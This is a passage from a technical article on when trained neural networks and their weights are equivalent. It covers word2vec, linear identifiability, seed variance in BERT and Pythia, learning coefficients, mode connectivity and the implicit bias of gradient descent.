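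So the third premise holds for word2vec. The first holds only if the vectors are long enough for every product to take its best value independently of the others, and in practice they are far too short. Several different tables of products may then be equally good. For example, suppose two words and two contexts have best products of 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest, and each vector is a single number. If the first word and first context get 1 and the others get 0, one cell of the table is off by 1. If all four get 0.71, every cell is off by about a half. Both solutions have a sum of squared errors of 1, the smallest possible. Their products differ, so no choice of A turns one solution into the other.

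Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers. The objective ended up between 6% and 39% away from its optimal value. Vectors that short cannot reach the optimum, so the gap reflects both the limits of the model and any failure of training to find the best vectors the model allows. Word pairs that never occur together also have a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match.

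The matrix A affects how well the vectors work, even though it doesn't change the loss. People usually compare words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Rotating the vectors preserves this cosine, but stretching them along one coordinate can change it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the cosine drops to 0.10, and the loss stays the same. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) argue in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that when one set of word vectors beats another on a benchmark, much of the difference may come from the arbitrary choice of A.

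Levy and Goldberg had already found a case of this when they factorised a table of word associations using singular value decomposition. The method produces scale factors that can be assigned to the words, the contexts, or both, and the products of the word and context vectors are the same in each case. Yet the word vectors did much better on semantic tasks when the scale factors were split equally between words and contexts than when they were all assigned to the words. Levy and Goldberg had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

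Other features of word vectors come from the data. The best-known is that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". If this were an exact equality, it would hold under any A, because a linear map preserves sums and differences. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, note that this structure already appears in the leading eigenvectors of the table of co-occurrence ratios, before any training. It persists even when all the word pairs that illustrate a relation, such as king–queen and man–woman, are removed from the text. Finding such an analogy in trained vectors therefore tells a reader more about English than the value of a single coordinate, which mostly reflects A.

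### The final layer of a language model

Modern language models end with the same kind of product. After its last layer, a model has a vector f(x) that represents the context x, and its final matrix contains a vector g(y) for every possible next token y. The probability of y is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities, their vectors f(x) differ only by an invertible linear map.

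The proof takes a few lines. Choose two tokens, a and b. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

log [p(a|x)/p(b|x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

A second model, f′ and g′, with the same probabilities must give the same ratio, so (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). If f(x) has M entries, choose M pairs of tokens and collect the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second model as the columns of L′. The M equations together are

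L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x)

If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A does not depend on x, so the same linear map relates the two models in every context.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L′ be invertible the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 tokens whose vectors do not all lie in some smaller subspace. This is easy to satisfy in a language model. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens, and their vectors have at most a few thousand entries.

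In many transformers, A has even less freedom. If the last step before the final matrix is RMSNorm, and its learned scale factors are multiplied into that matrix, all the vectors f(x) have the same length. As long as they point in enough different directions, A can only be a rotation or reflection, the same freedom described earlier for the residual stream.

Suppose a direction in f(x) separates sentences about the past from sentences about the present. The theorem implies that every other model with the same predictions has a matching direction, which one can compute from A. But the theorem doesn't restrict how the layers compute f, and two networks could produce the same f with different numbers of layers. It therefore leaves open the weights of the earlier layers, where interpretability researchers do much of their work.

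Roeder and colleagues also tested whether real models come close to this linear relation. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible and gives a score of 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other. In small image models, the similarity increased with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, from 64 to 8,192. They then ran about 2,000 sentences through four versions of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were much more alike across versions than three earlier layers were. Those versions differ in size and don't give identical probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, and the comparison shows only that their last layers tend to behave as the theorem would predict.

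### Nearly equal predictions

No two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities, so in practice it matters whether models with nearly equal predictions also have nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that, for any KL divergence above zero, however small, two models can be at least that close and still have vectors f(x) that are far from any linear relation.

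Their construction starts with a model in which every g(y) has the same length ρ and every f(x) points mostly towards one token's vector. To make the second model, they shuffle the token vectors, so that "cat" might get the direction that "ship" had, and move each f(x) along with its token. Every context keeps the same most likely token, with about the same probability, but the tokens have different neighbours and the runners-up have different probabilities. As ρ grows, the probability of the top token approaches 1 in both models, so the runners-up hardly matter and the KL divergence goes to zero. The vectors f(x) do not change as ρ grows. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18, while the canonical correlation between the two models stayed at or below 0.001.

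This is consistent with the proof by Roeder and colleagues, which uses the ratios between token probabilities, including those of very unlikely tokens. The KL divergence and the loss weight each token by its probability. If a token has probability one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other, the logarithms differ by 6.9, but the token adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. At most points in ordinary text, only a few continuations are plausible, so training only weakly constrains the ratios that would link the two models' representations.

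Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with f(x) restricted to two numbers. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. The ten classes also have to line up around a circle in two dimensions, where each can have only two neighbours, whereas a language model has thousands of dimensions.

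Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models' predictions that, when small enough, guarantees similar representations. It compares log-probabilities after rescaling each token's values by how much they vary, so rare tokens count as much as common ones. If the distance is at most ε, a matching measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. For a model with M = 2,048, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00024, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for it to apply. But in experiments on artificial data, with up to twenty seeds per network size, wider networks had closer predictions by this measure and more similar representations, so the theorem's worst case may become less typical as networks grow. They note that extending these results to earlier layers would first require a theorem like Roeder's for those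 layers, which nobody has proved.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

The premises so far concern what could happen, and experiments that change only the random seed show what happens in practice. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind that is still among the clearest. The researchers further trained a hundred copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on the same task. Every copy started from the same pre-trained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top differed.

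The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On test questions like those in the training data, the hundred networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that predicts "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first will get this wrong. On questions of this type, where guessing would score 50%, the networks scored from 0% to 66%.

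*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies using syntax and those relying on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss, with higher loss in between. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to a learner with few built-in biases. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "underspecification" for cases where networks satisfy the objective equally well on the data but behave differently elsewhere.

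Networks that are equally good overall will get slightly different scores on a test by luck, because the test has a limited number of questions. This luck could not produce a range from 0% to 66%, but it accounts for some of the smaller differences between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* separates it from real differences in ability by training BERT a thousand times on another language task. For the smaller version of BERT, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for unlimited questions was 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all the variation reflected real differences in ability.

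Those experiments varied only the last stage of training. More recent ones train whole language models from scratch with different seeds. The models reach nearly the same final loss, as the earlier figures showed, but they compute different functions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also combined the predictions of models trained with different seeds, which lowered the loss. Combining models that all computed the same function would not have lowered it. Varying only the initial weights, or only the data order, gave most of the reduction.

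*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* measures the average KL divergence, over the course of training, between the predictions of models that differ only in seed. It uses five seeds of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million weights. For the first 16 steps, all the models give nearly uniform probabilities, so their predictions are similar. Up to about step 256, they become more alike as they learn how frequent each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use context in different ways and quickly diverge. After that they slowly become more similar again, and the larger models do so faster. The smallest models end up about as far apart as they were at the start.

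The loss fell throughout training, even while the models were growing apart, so a group of models can all improve while their predictions become less alike. By the end of training, the models converge on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, their predictions are further apart than before training. This is consistent with the loss being an average, to which rare words contribute little. The trend with size suggests that larger models would agree better, but the largest one here has 410 million weights, and extending the trend to models a thousand times larger would be a guess.

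Agreement on multiple-choice questions followed a similar course in the experiments of van der Wal and colleagues, peaking at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then falling to the 0.5 mentioned earlier. Two of the ten runs of the 410-million-weight model had loss spikes during training and finished as outliers in accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the predictions of these two runs differed much more from those of the other runs than the other runs' predictions differed from one another.

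Some measurements are far more sensitive to the seed than others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy varied greatly on most benchmarks, even among models that had seen the data in the same order, while perplexity (a restatement of the loss) and one sentence-completion benchmark were relatively stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a 35-billion-weight model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Scores varied more across three seeds than they did with any change to the data or training recipe in the study. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and the average length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. Three runs are very few, but the likely explanation is that every training example showed which language to use and roughly how much to write,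 whereas much less of the data was relevant to any particular test question.

A model may also keep traces of its seed that no benchmark measures. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which language models retained identifiable traces of their training seed.

Training does not reach a single best function for the language models in these studies, so the second premise fails for them. The objective does fix the probabilities of common words in common contexts, the language of the output, and the statistics behind word analogies. It constrains behaviour much less in rare contexts and on unusual tests, so a claim about the weights that depends on behaviour there may hold for one seed but not another.

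### When two trained systems count as the same

In *Position*, Glukhov (2026) goes further and argues from facts like these that a trained model has no identity of its own, and that whether two models are "the same" is a convention. The question has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to be identifiable and traceable.

He argues that behavioural tests can prove that two models differ but not that they are the same, because any set of tests is finite and the models may differ on an untried input. Internal structure cannot establish sameness either, because renumbering and rotation give endless weight settings for the same function, and none of them is privileged. He therefore asks anyone who calls two models the same to state what they mean. They could specify a range of inputs and how much behaviour may differ on them, a rule that selects one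 standard representative from each class of equivalent weights, or the conditions under which two training runs count as the same process.

Glukhov's point about behaviour is right for a tester who knows only the models' answers. He bases it on the universal approximation theorem, by which sufficiently large networks can approximate practically any function, and so can agree on all the tests and differ elsewhere. A fixed architecture can represent fewer functions. For the network f(x) = abx, the answer to one nonzero input determines the whole function. For deep ReLU networks, Stock and Gribonval give conditions under which finitely many inputs distinguish a weight setting from all others near it, apart from rescaled copies. No such result covers distant settings or large language models, so Glukhov's practical advice stands for those. Even there, the limit is on what a tester can know, and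 whether two models agree everywhere doesn't depend on what anyone calls them.

Someone who has the weights can sometimes prove without any tests that two networks compute the same function on all inputs, by finding a renumbering that turns one file into the other. This also weakens the point about structure, because two files can describe the same network in different numberings, just as two maps can give the same place different coordinates. Glukhov partly accepts this, since his remedy is to state which differences between weight settings to ignore. The choice among the four relations at the start of this section, or others like them, is conventional, but once someone has chosen, the answer depends on the networks.

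His proposal to use tolerances has its own problem, because "behaves the same to within 1%" is not transitive, just like the penny tolerance for coins. A hundred small updates could produce a very different model even though each version counts as the same as the one before. Comparing each version with a fixed original avoids this drift. Dividing behaviour into fixed bands gives proper equivalence classes, but two almost identical models may fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

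Defining a model by its training process requires deciding whether the random seed is part of that process. Without the seed, the definition treats the BERT copy that scored 0% on reversed sentences and the one that scored 66% as the same model. Even with the seed included, two runs can end with different weights because of the rounding differences described earlier.

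## How large the set of equally good weights is

The weight settings with the same or nearly the same loss as a trained network usually include more than renumbered and rescaled copies of it. One can describe the size of this set by counting its dimensions, measuring the volume of weights close to it, or checking whether it is all in one piece.

### Degeneracy and symmetry

A weight setting is degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some direction with little or no change in the loss. Parameter symmetries produce some of these flat directions. For instance, rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the loss unchanged at every weight setting and on every dataset. Other flat directions exist only at particular weights or on particular data.

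Lengyel, Highnam and colleagues (2020), in *GENNI*, study a small network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = c·ReLU(ax) + d·ReLU(bx)

The network f(x) = c ReLU(ax) + d ReLU(bx) has four weights, and rescaling its two neurons accounts for two free dimensions. If a is positive and b is negative, f has slope ac for positive inputs and bd for negative inputs. The function fixes both products, so no other dimensions are free. If a and b are both positive, f is zero for negative inputs and has slope ac + bd for positive ones. The function then fixes only that sum, which leaves three dimensions free. The third comes from moving slope between the neurons, for example from ac = 1 and bd = 2 to ac = 2 and bd = 1. The same change would alter f if b were negative, so it isn't a parameter symmetry, which has to preserve f for all weights.

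Lengyel and colleagues looked for ways to change the weights without changing the outputs, using plots instead of algebra. They trained networks from random starting weights to imitate a reference network, then plotted slices of weight space that passed through several of the trained networks. One slice contained two intersecting surfaces shaped like hyperbolas, as expected from rescaling and renumbering. It also contained a hole that neither symmetry obviously explains. The plots include every setting of the weights whose outputs were close enough to the reference network's on a sample of inputs, so they show nearly equivalent networks as well as exactly equivalent ones.

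Attention layers have exceptional settings too. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that, without rotary encoding, all equivalent settings of an attention layer can be reached by renumbering the heads and applying the invertible matrices described earlier. The theorem requires every head's matrices to have full rank, and no two heads to have the same product of query and key matrices. If two heads have the same product, they draw on the same tokens in the same proportions, and a single invertible matrix of twice the usual size can mix their values. For heads of size 64, this raises the number of free dimensions in their values from 8,192 to 16,384. Almost no randomly chosen setting has two such heads.

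The data can also create flat directions. In the earlier network ReLU(x) + v·ReLU(−x), changing v does not affect the loss if all training inputs are nonnegative.

### Counting free dimensions

Suppose a network with d weights must produce exact target values for k outputs on each of n training examples. That gives nk equations in d unknowns. If the equations are independent near a solution, the solutions there form a smooth surface with d − nk dimensions. The two-weight network has one equation, ab = 1, which leaves one free dimension. ResNet18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images in ten classes, which gives 500,000 equations. If these equations were independent, an exact fit would leave about 10.5 million free dimensions.

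This argument applies only when a model has more weights than equations, and language models usually have far fewer weights than equations. The 410-million-weight Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 700 per weight. Any degeneracy in such a model has to come from something else, such as symmetries, idle neurons, or weights that matter only for rare text.

Researchers also use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to look for flat directions. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. For the two-weight network, with loss (ab − 1)²/2, the eigenvalues at any point on the curve ab = 1 are 0 along the curve and a² + b² perpendicular to it. The second eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. How sharply the loss rises around a solution therefore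 depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The loss can change even in a direction where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. For example, the loss a⁴ has zero curvature at a = 0 but rises on both sides. For the loss (ab)², both eigenvalues are zero at the origin, but the loss is constant only along the two axes and rises in every other direction. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore only an upper limit on the dimension of the flat set. In a large network, computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the count also depends on a cutoff that the researcher chooses.

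### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The theory describes how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε gets smaller.

Suppose two weights, a and b, each range from −1 to 1, and ε is 0.0001. If the loss is a² + b², the region where it is below ε is a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is a², the region is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with an area of 0.04. If the loss is (ab)², the product ab must lie between −0.01 and 0.01. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every b qualifies when a is below 0.01, which gives an area of 0.01. For larger a, b must be below 0.01/a, which adds 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046. The four quarters have equal areas, so the total is about 0.22.

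| Loss | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (ab)² | 0.22 | 0.032 | 1/2 | 2 |

Watanabe showed that, under some technical conditions, the volume for small ε is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. In the third example the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross, which makes m equal to 2. The logarithm then slows the shrinkage, so making ε a hundred times smaller divides the area by about 7 instead of 10.

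*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) applies the same law to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. A lower λ means more of the nearby settings are almost as good. Each time the permitted error halves, specifying the weights takes about λ more bits.

In the first two examples, 2λ equals the number of directions that are not flat, but this isn't true in general. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss a²b⁴, where λ is 1/4 at the origin, so 2λ is only 1/2. The loss rises so slowly away from the line b = 0 that this direction contributes less to 2λ than an ordinary one.

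The coefficient depends on the task as well as the architecture. If the two-weight network has to return its input, its solutions form a smooth curve with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere. If it has to return zero for every input, the loss is proportional to (ab)², and m is 2 where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross. Lau and colleagues prove that λ, unlike curvature, doesn't change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. It is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the curvatures there differ by a factor of fifty.

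Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning gives more probability to those with a lower λ. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. Gradient descent does not necessarily favor the same solutions.

### Estimating the coefficient in real networks

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weight settings near the trained weights w* and see how much higher their loss is. A setting w comes up with probability proportional to

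exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the loss on n training examples, β controls how strongly the sampling prefers a low loss, and γ keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

We can see why this works by ignoring γ and assuming that the volume law holds with m = 1. The amount of weight space at height u above the minimum is then proportional to u^(λ−1), and the sampling multiplies this by exp(−nβu). The average of u under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ.

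The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step resembles a training step on a random batch, plus a pull back towards w* and some random noise. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a typical set-up for small transformers, with eight separate runs of 4,000 steps and the first 2,500 steps of each run discarded. To choose the step size and nβ, the researchers tried many combinations and looked for a range in which the estimate no longer depended on the step size.

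The best test of the method uses deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the true coefficients. Lau and colleagues made accurate estimates for these networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found lower estimates with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, even when the training loss was practically zero in all cases. But nobody knows the true values for ResNet18, so they advise comparing estimates only between similar models.

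Since then, researchers have applied the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model (a network that scores the answers of other models). *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites this work and criticises it for lacking a standard for how far the samples may move from the trained weights, and for not separating the estimate from the Fisher information, an older measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight.

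Both problems follow from the formula. In a direction where the loss rises as hx²/2, an ideal sampler contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to a half if nβh is much larger than γ, and close to zero if it is much smaller. Near an ordinary quadratic minimum, then, the method simply counts the directions whose curvature is above a cutoff set by γ and nβ, and for a model that fits its data well, the curvature is essentially the Fisher information. An estimate has to differ from this count to show anything that curvature doesn't.

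The transformer experiments used γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.00005. In a completely flat direction, γ alone would let a weight spread with a standard deviation of 10, but 4,000 steps with noise of variance 0.00005 per step spread it by only about 0.45. The length of the run therefore limits how much of a flat region the samples can reach.

There is no proof that SGLD samples correctly in this setting, and *From Global to Local* (2025) describes why it works well as an open theoretical problem. The samples also have losses above the minimum, while λ describes the limit as ε goes to zero. In the (ab)² example, calculating λ from the two areas in the table gives 0.43 instead of 0.5. The formula also assumes that w* is a local minimum. Language model training often stops before reaching one, so the sampler may find lower losses nearby and the estimate may even be negative.

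Exact values for small nonlinear networks would give more ways to check the estimates, but they are hard to derive. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), an earlier formula is far from the known value in some cases.

### Whether separate solutions are connected

The local coefficient describes the region around one solution. Two training runs usually reach solutions that are far apart, and the low-loss weights around one solution may or may not connect to those around the other.

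In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but no continuous path of equally good weights connects them. Along any such path a has to pass through zero, where ab = 0 and the loss is 0.5. Adding a second neuron, so that f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, makes a zero-loss path possible. One can lower a₁b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising a₂b₂ from 0 to 1, reverse the signs of a₁ and b₁ while their product is 0, and then return both products to their original values. The slope can stay at 1 throughout, so the loss remains zero.

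In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues connected independently trained image networks by bent or curved paths along which the loss stayed nearly constant. Keeping the loss low along a straight line is harder. Researchers measure this with the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. The barrier is usually large between networks with different initial weights.

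A loss barrier between two runs can be due entirely to how their neurons are numbered. In the network with two neurons, suppose run A ends with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0, and run B ends with a₁ = b₁ = 0 and a₂ = b₂ = 1. Halfway between them, all four weights are 0.5, the slope is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. If we first renumber B's neurons to match A's, the two runs have the same weights and there is no barrier.

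Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the solutions stochastic gradient descent finds generally have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably renumbered. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed fast ways to find such a renumbering. One method pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights, layer by layer, repeating until the pairing stops changing. With these methods, they connected large image networks by a straight line with no barrier.

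The result originally required networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual and a particular kind of normalisation (*Mode Combinability*, 2023). Jordan and colleagues later removed the restriction on normalisation, but width still matters. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the barriers between ResNet-20 image classifiers remain large after renumbering at both the standard width and twice that width. Width probably matters because each neuron in a wide network has a close counterpart in the other network, while narrow networks divide the computation among their neurons in ways that no pairing can match.

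Even so, renumbering reveals something the two networks share. At 16 times the usual width, Kiss and colleagues moved each network a tenth of the way towards a renumbered partner, and its test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards the same partner without renumbering lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made practically no difference.

Aligning two transformers takes more than renumbering because their residual streams can also differ by a rotation, as described earlier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) searched for both a rotation and a renumbering of neurons and heads, using gradient descent to lower the loss near the middle of the line between the two networks. The table gives the barriers they found for small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and for two six-layer language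 models similar to GPT-2.

| Alignment | Image transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Trained renumbering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Trained renumbering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Once extended to rotations, the conjecture held for the image transformers but not completely for the language models. A barrier of 0.41 means the typical probability of the correct next token at the worst point on the line is about a third lower than the average for the two original models. A better search might lower the barrier further. Tran and colleagues also tested many transformers and found that whether low-loss lines exist depends heavily on how the model encodes word order. These results don't establish how far separately trained models with billions of weights are connected.

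A low barrier shows only that the loss stays low along the line between two networks. The networks can still compute different functions, because renumbering and rotation don't change what either one computes.

### Behaviour, dynamics and weights

Dimensions, volumes and barriers all describe weights in relation to the loss. How much the networks in the set differ in other ways is a further question, and a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute measured this at three levels. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their neurons' outputs back in at the next step:

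h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t, the hidden state, is the list of neuron outputs. The networks learned four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and keeping track of a position from speed and direction. In the basic set-up, 50 networks with 128 neurons each learned each task, starting from different random weights. Training stopped soon after the error reached a fixed threshold, so all the networks for a task had similar losses.

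The researchers then measured how much the networks differed:

- For behaviour, they made the trials (or, in the comparison task, the delays) twice as long as in training and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's hidden states that predicts the next state from earlier ones, and compared the rules after finding the best rotation between them.
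- For weights, they took the distance between the matrices W_h after finding the best renumbering of neurons.

They varied four factors, with these effects on the differences between networks:

| Factor increased | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | less varied | less varied | more varied |
| Feature learning | more varied | less varied | more varied |
| Network size | less varied | less varied | less varied |
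| Structural regularisation | less varied | less varied | less varied |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal responses, rather than combining the random ones it started with. Structural regularisation is a penalty that pushes many weights to zero or restricts the recurrent matrix to a few main patterns.

Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights less similar, whether the added difficulty came from more channels, a longer delay or an extra output. They suggest that a hard task allows fewer ways of computing the answer, but also makes the weights move further from their random starting points. In support of this, they found that weights did move further on harder tasks, and that directly increasing feature learning also made the dynamics more similar and the weights less similar.

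However, the weight measure corrects only for renumbering, not for the sign flips that tanh neurons also allow. Two equivalent networks can therefore count as far apart, and the distance grows with the size of their weights. If harder tasks lead to larger weights, this may explain some of the increase.

Increasing feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour on long trials more varied, so similar internal activity during training did not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks overfit to the trial lengths used in training. The researchers also held feature learning constant when they tested the effect of network size, but under the usual settings, wider networks do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics more varied.

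Comparing seeds can also underestimate how many solutions a task allows. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each new network when its activity is linearly predictable from that of earlier ones. On the tasks studied, standard training tends to produce networks that store information in stable or slowly changing states. The penalised networks solved the same tasks by holding the information in constantly changing patterns of activity, and some did better than the usual solutions on difficult tests outside the training conditions.

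## What picks one weight setting out of the set

A training procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. The bias is implicit because it doesn't come from a term in the loss, such as a penalty on large weights. Large networks can fit their training data in ways that would fail on new data, yet they usually do well on new data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a widespread belief that implicit bias is a key reason for this.

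Implicit bias can affect both which function a network learns and which of the equivalent weight settings represents it. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, every solution computes the same function, so only the choice of weights needs explaining.

### A quantity that stays constant

If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow. For the two-weight network, with loss (ab − 1)²/2, they change at the rates

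da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a

The rate of change of a² is 2a × da/dt, or −2(ab − 1)ab. The rate of change of b² is the same, so a² − b² never changes.

The starting value of a² − b² determines where a run ends. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) has a² − b² = 3.99, so it ends near (2.06, 0.49), the only point with that value on the positive branch of ab = 1. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.2) has a² − b² = −0.03 and ends near (0.99, 1.01). Small initial weights lead to nearly equal final weights because the difference between their squares is small.

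### Step size

Real training takes steps of finite size. With learning rate η, one step multiplies a² − b² by

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from (2, 0.1) multiplies the difference between the squared weights by 0.9936. Small decreases like this explain why the run described earlier ended at (2.05, 0.49) instead of (2.06, 0.49).

Larger steps have a much bigger effect, because they make some solutions unstable. At a small distance u from the curve of solutions, the loss is about hu²/2, where the curvature h is a² + b². A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes u to (1 − ηh)u, which brings the weights closer to the curve only if ηh is less than 2. At (2.06, 0.49) the curvature is 4.46, so the solution is unstable for learning rates above about 0.45. The solution (1, 1) has the lowest curvature, 2, and is stable for learning rates below 1.

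Suppose a run starts at (2, 0.1) with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step overshoots, taking ab from 0.2 to 1.84, and the second takes it back to 0.08. The swings then die down, and the run converges near (1.57, 0.64), where the curvature is only 2.88. The function and starting weights are the same as before, but the final weights differ. Large learning rates also rule out sharply curved solutions in larger networks, which may partly explain why Lau and colleagues estimated lower learning coefficients at higher learning rates.

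### Conserved quantities in larger networks

The rescaling symmetry keeps a² − b² constant during training. Raising a by a small fraction and lowering b by the same fraction leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in the direction (a, −b). This is also the direction in which a² − b² increases fastest. Training moves at right angles to it, so a² − b² doesn't change.

Similar quantities exist wherever a network has a scaling symmetry. For a ReLU neuron, the constant is the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. For an attention head without rotary encoding, it is the matrix

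W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ

In a head of size 64, this matrix has 2,080 independent entries, whereas the query and key matrices have 4,096 free dimensions. The other 2,016 dimensions are rotations, which have no constant of this kind. A function can't increase all the way round a circle, because it would have to end higher than it started at the same point.

These quantities are exactly constant only for gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no weight decay. Under those conditions, they stay constant even with random batches, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetries as the full loss.

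### Smallest weights and largest margins

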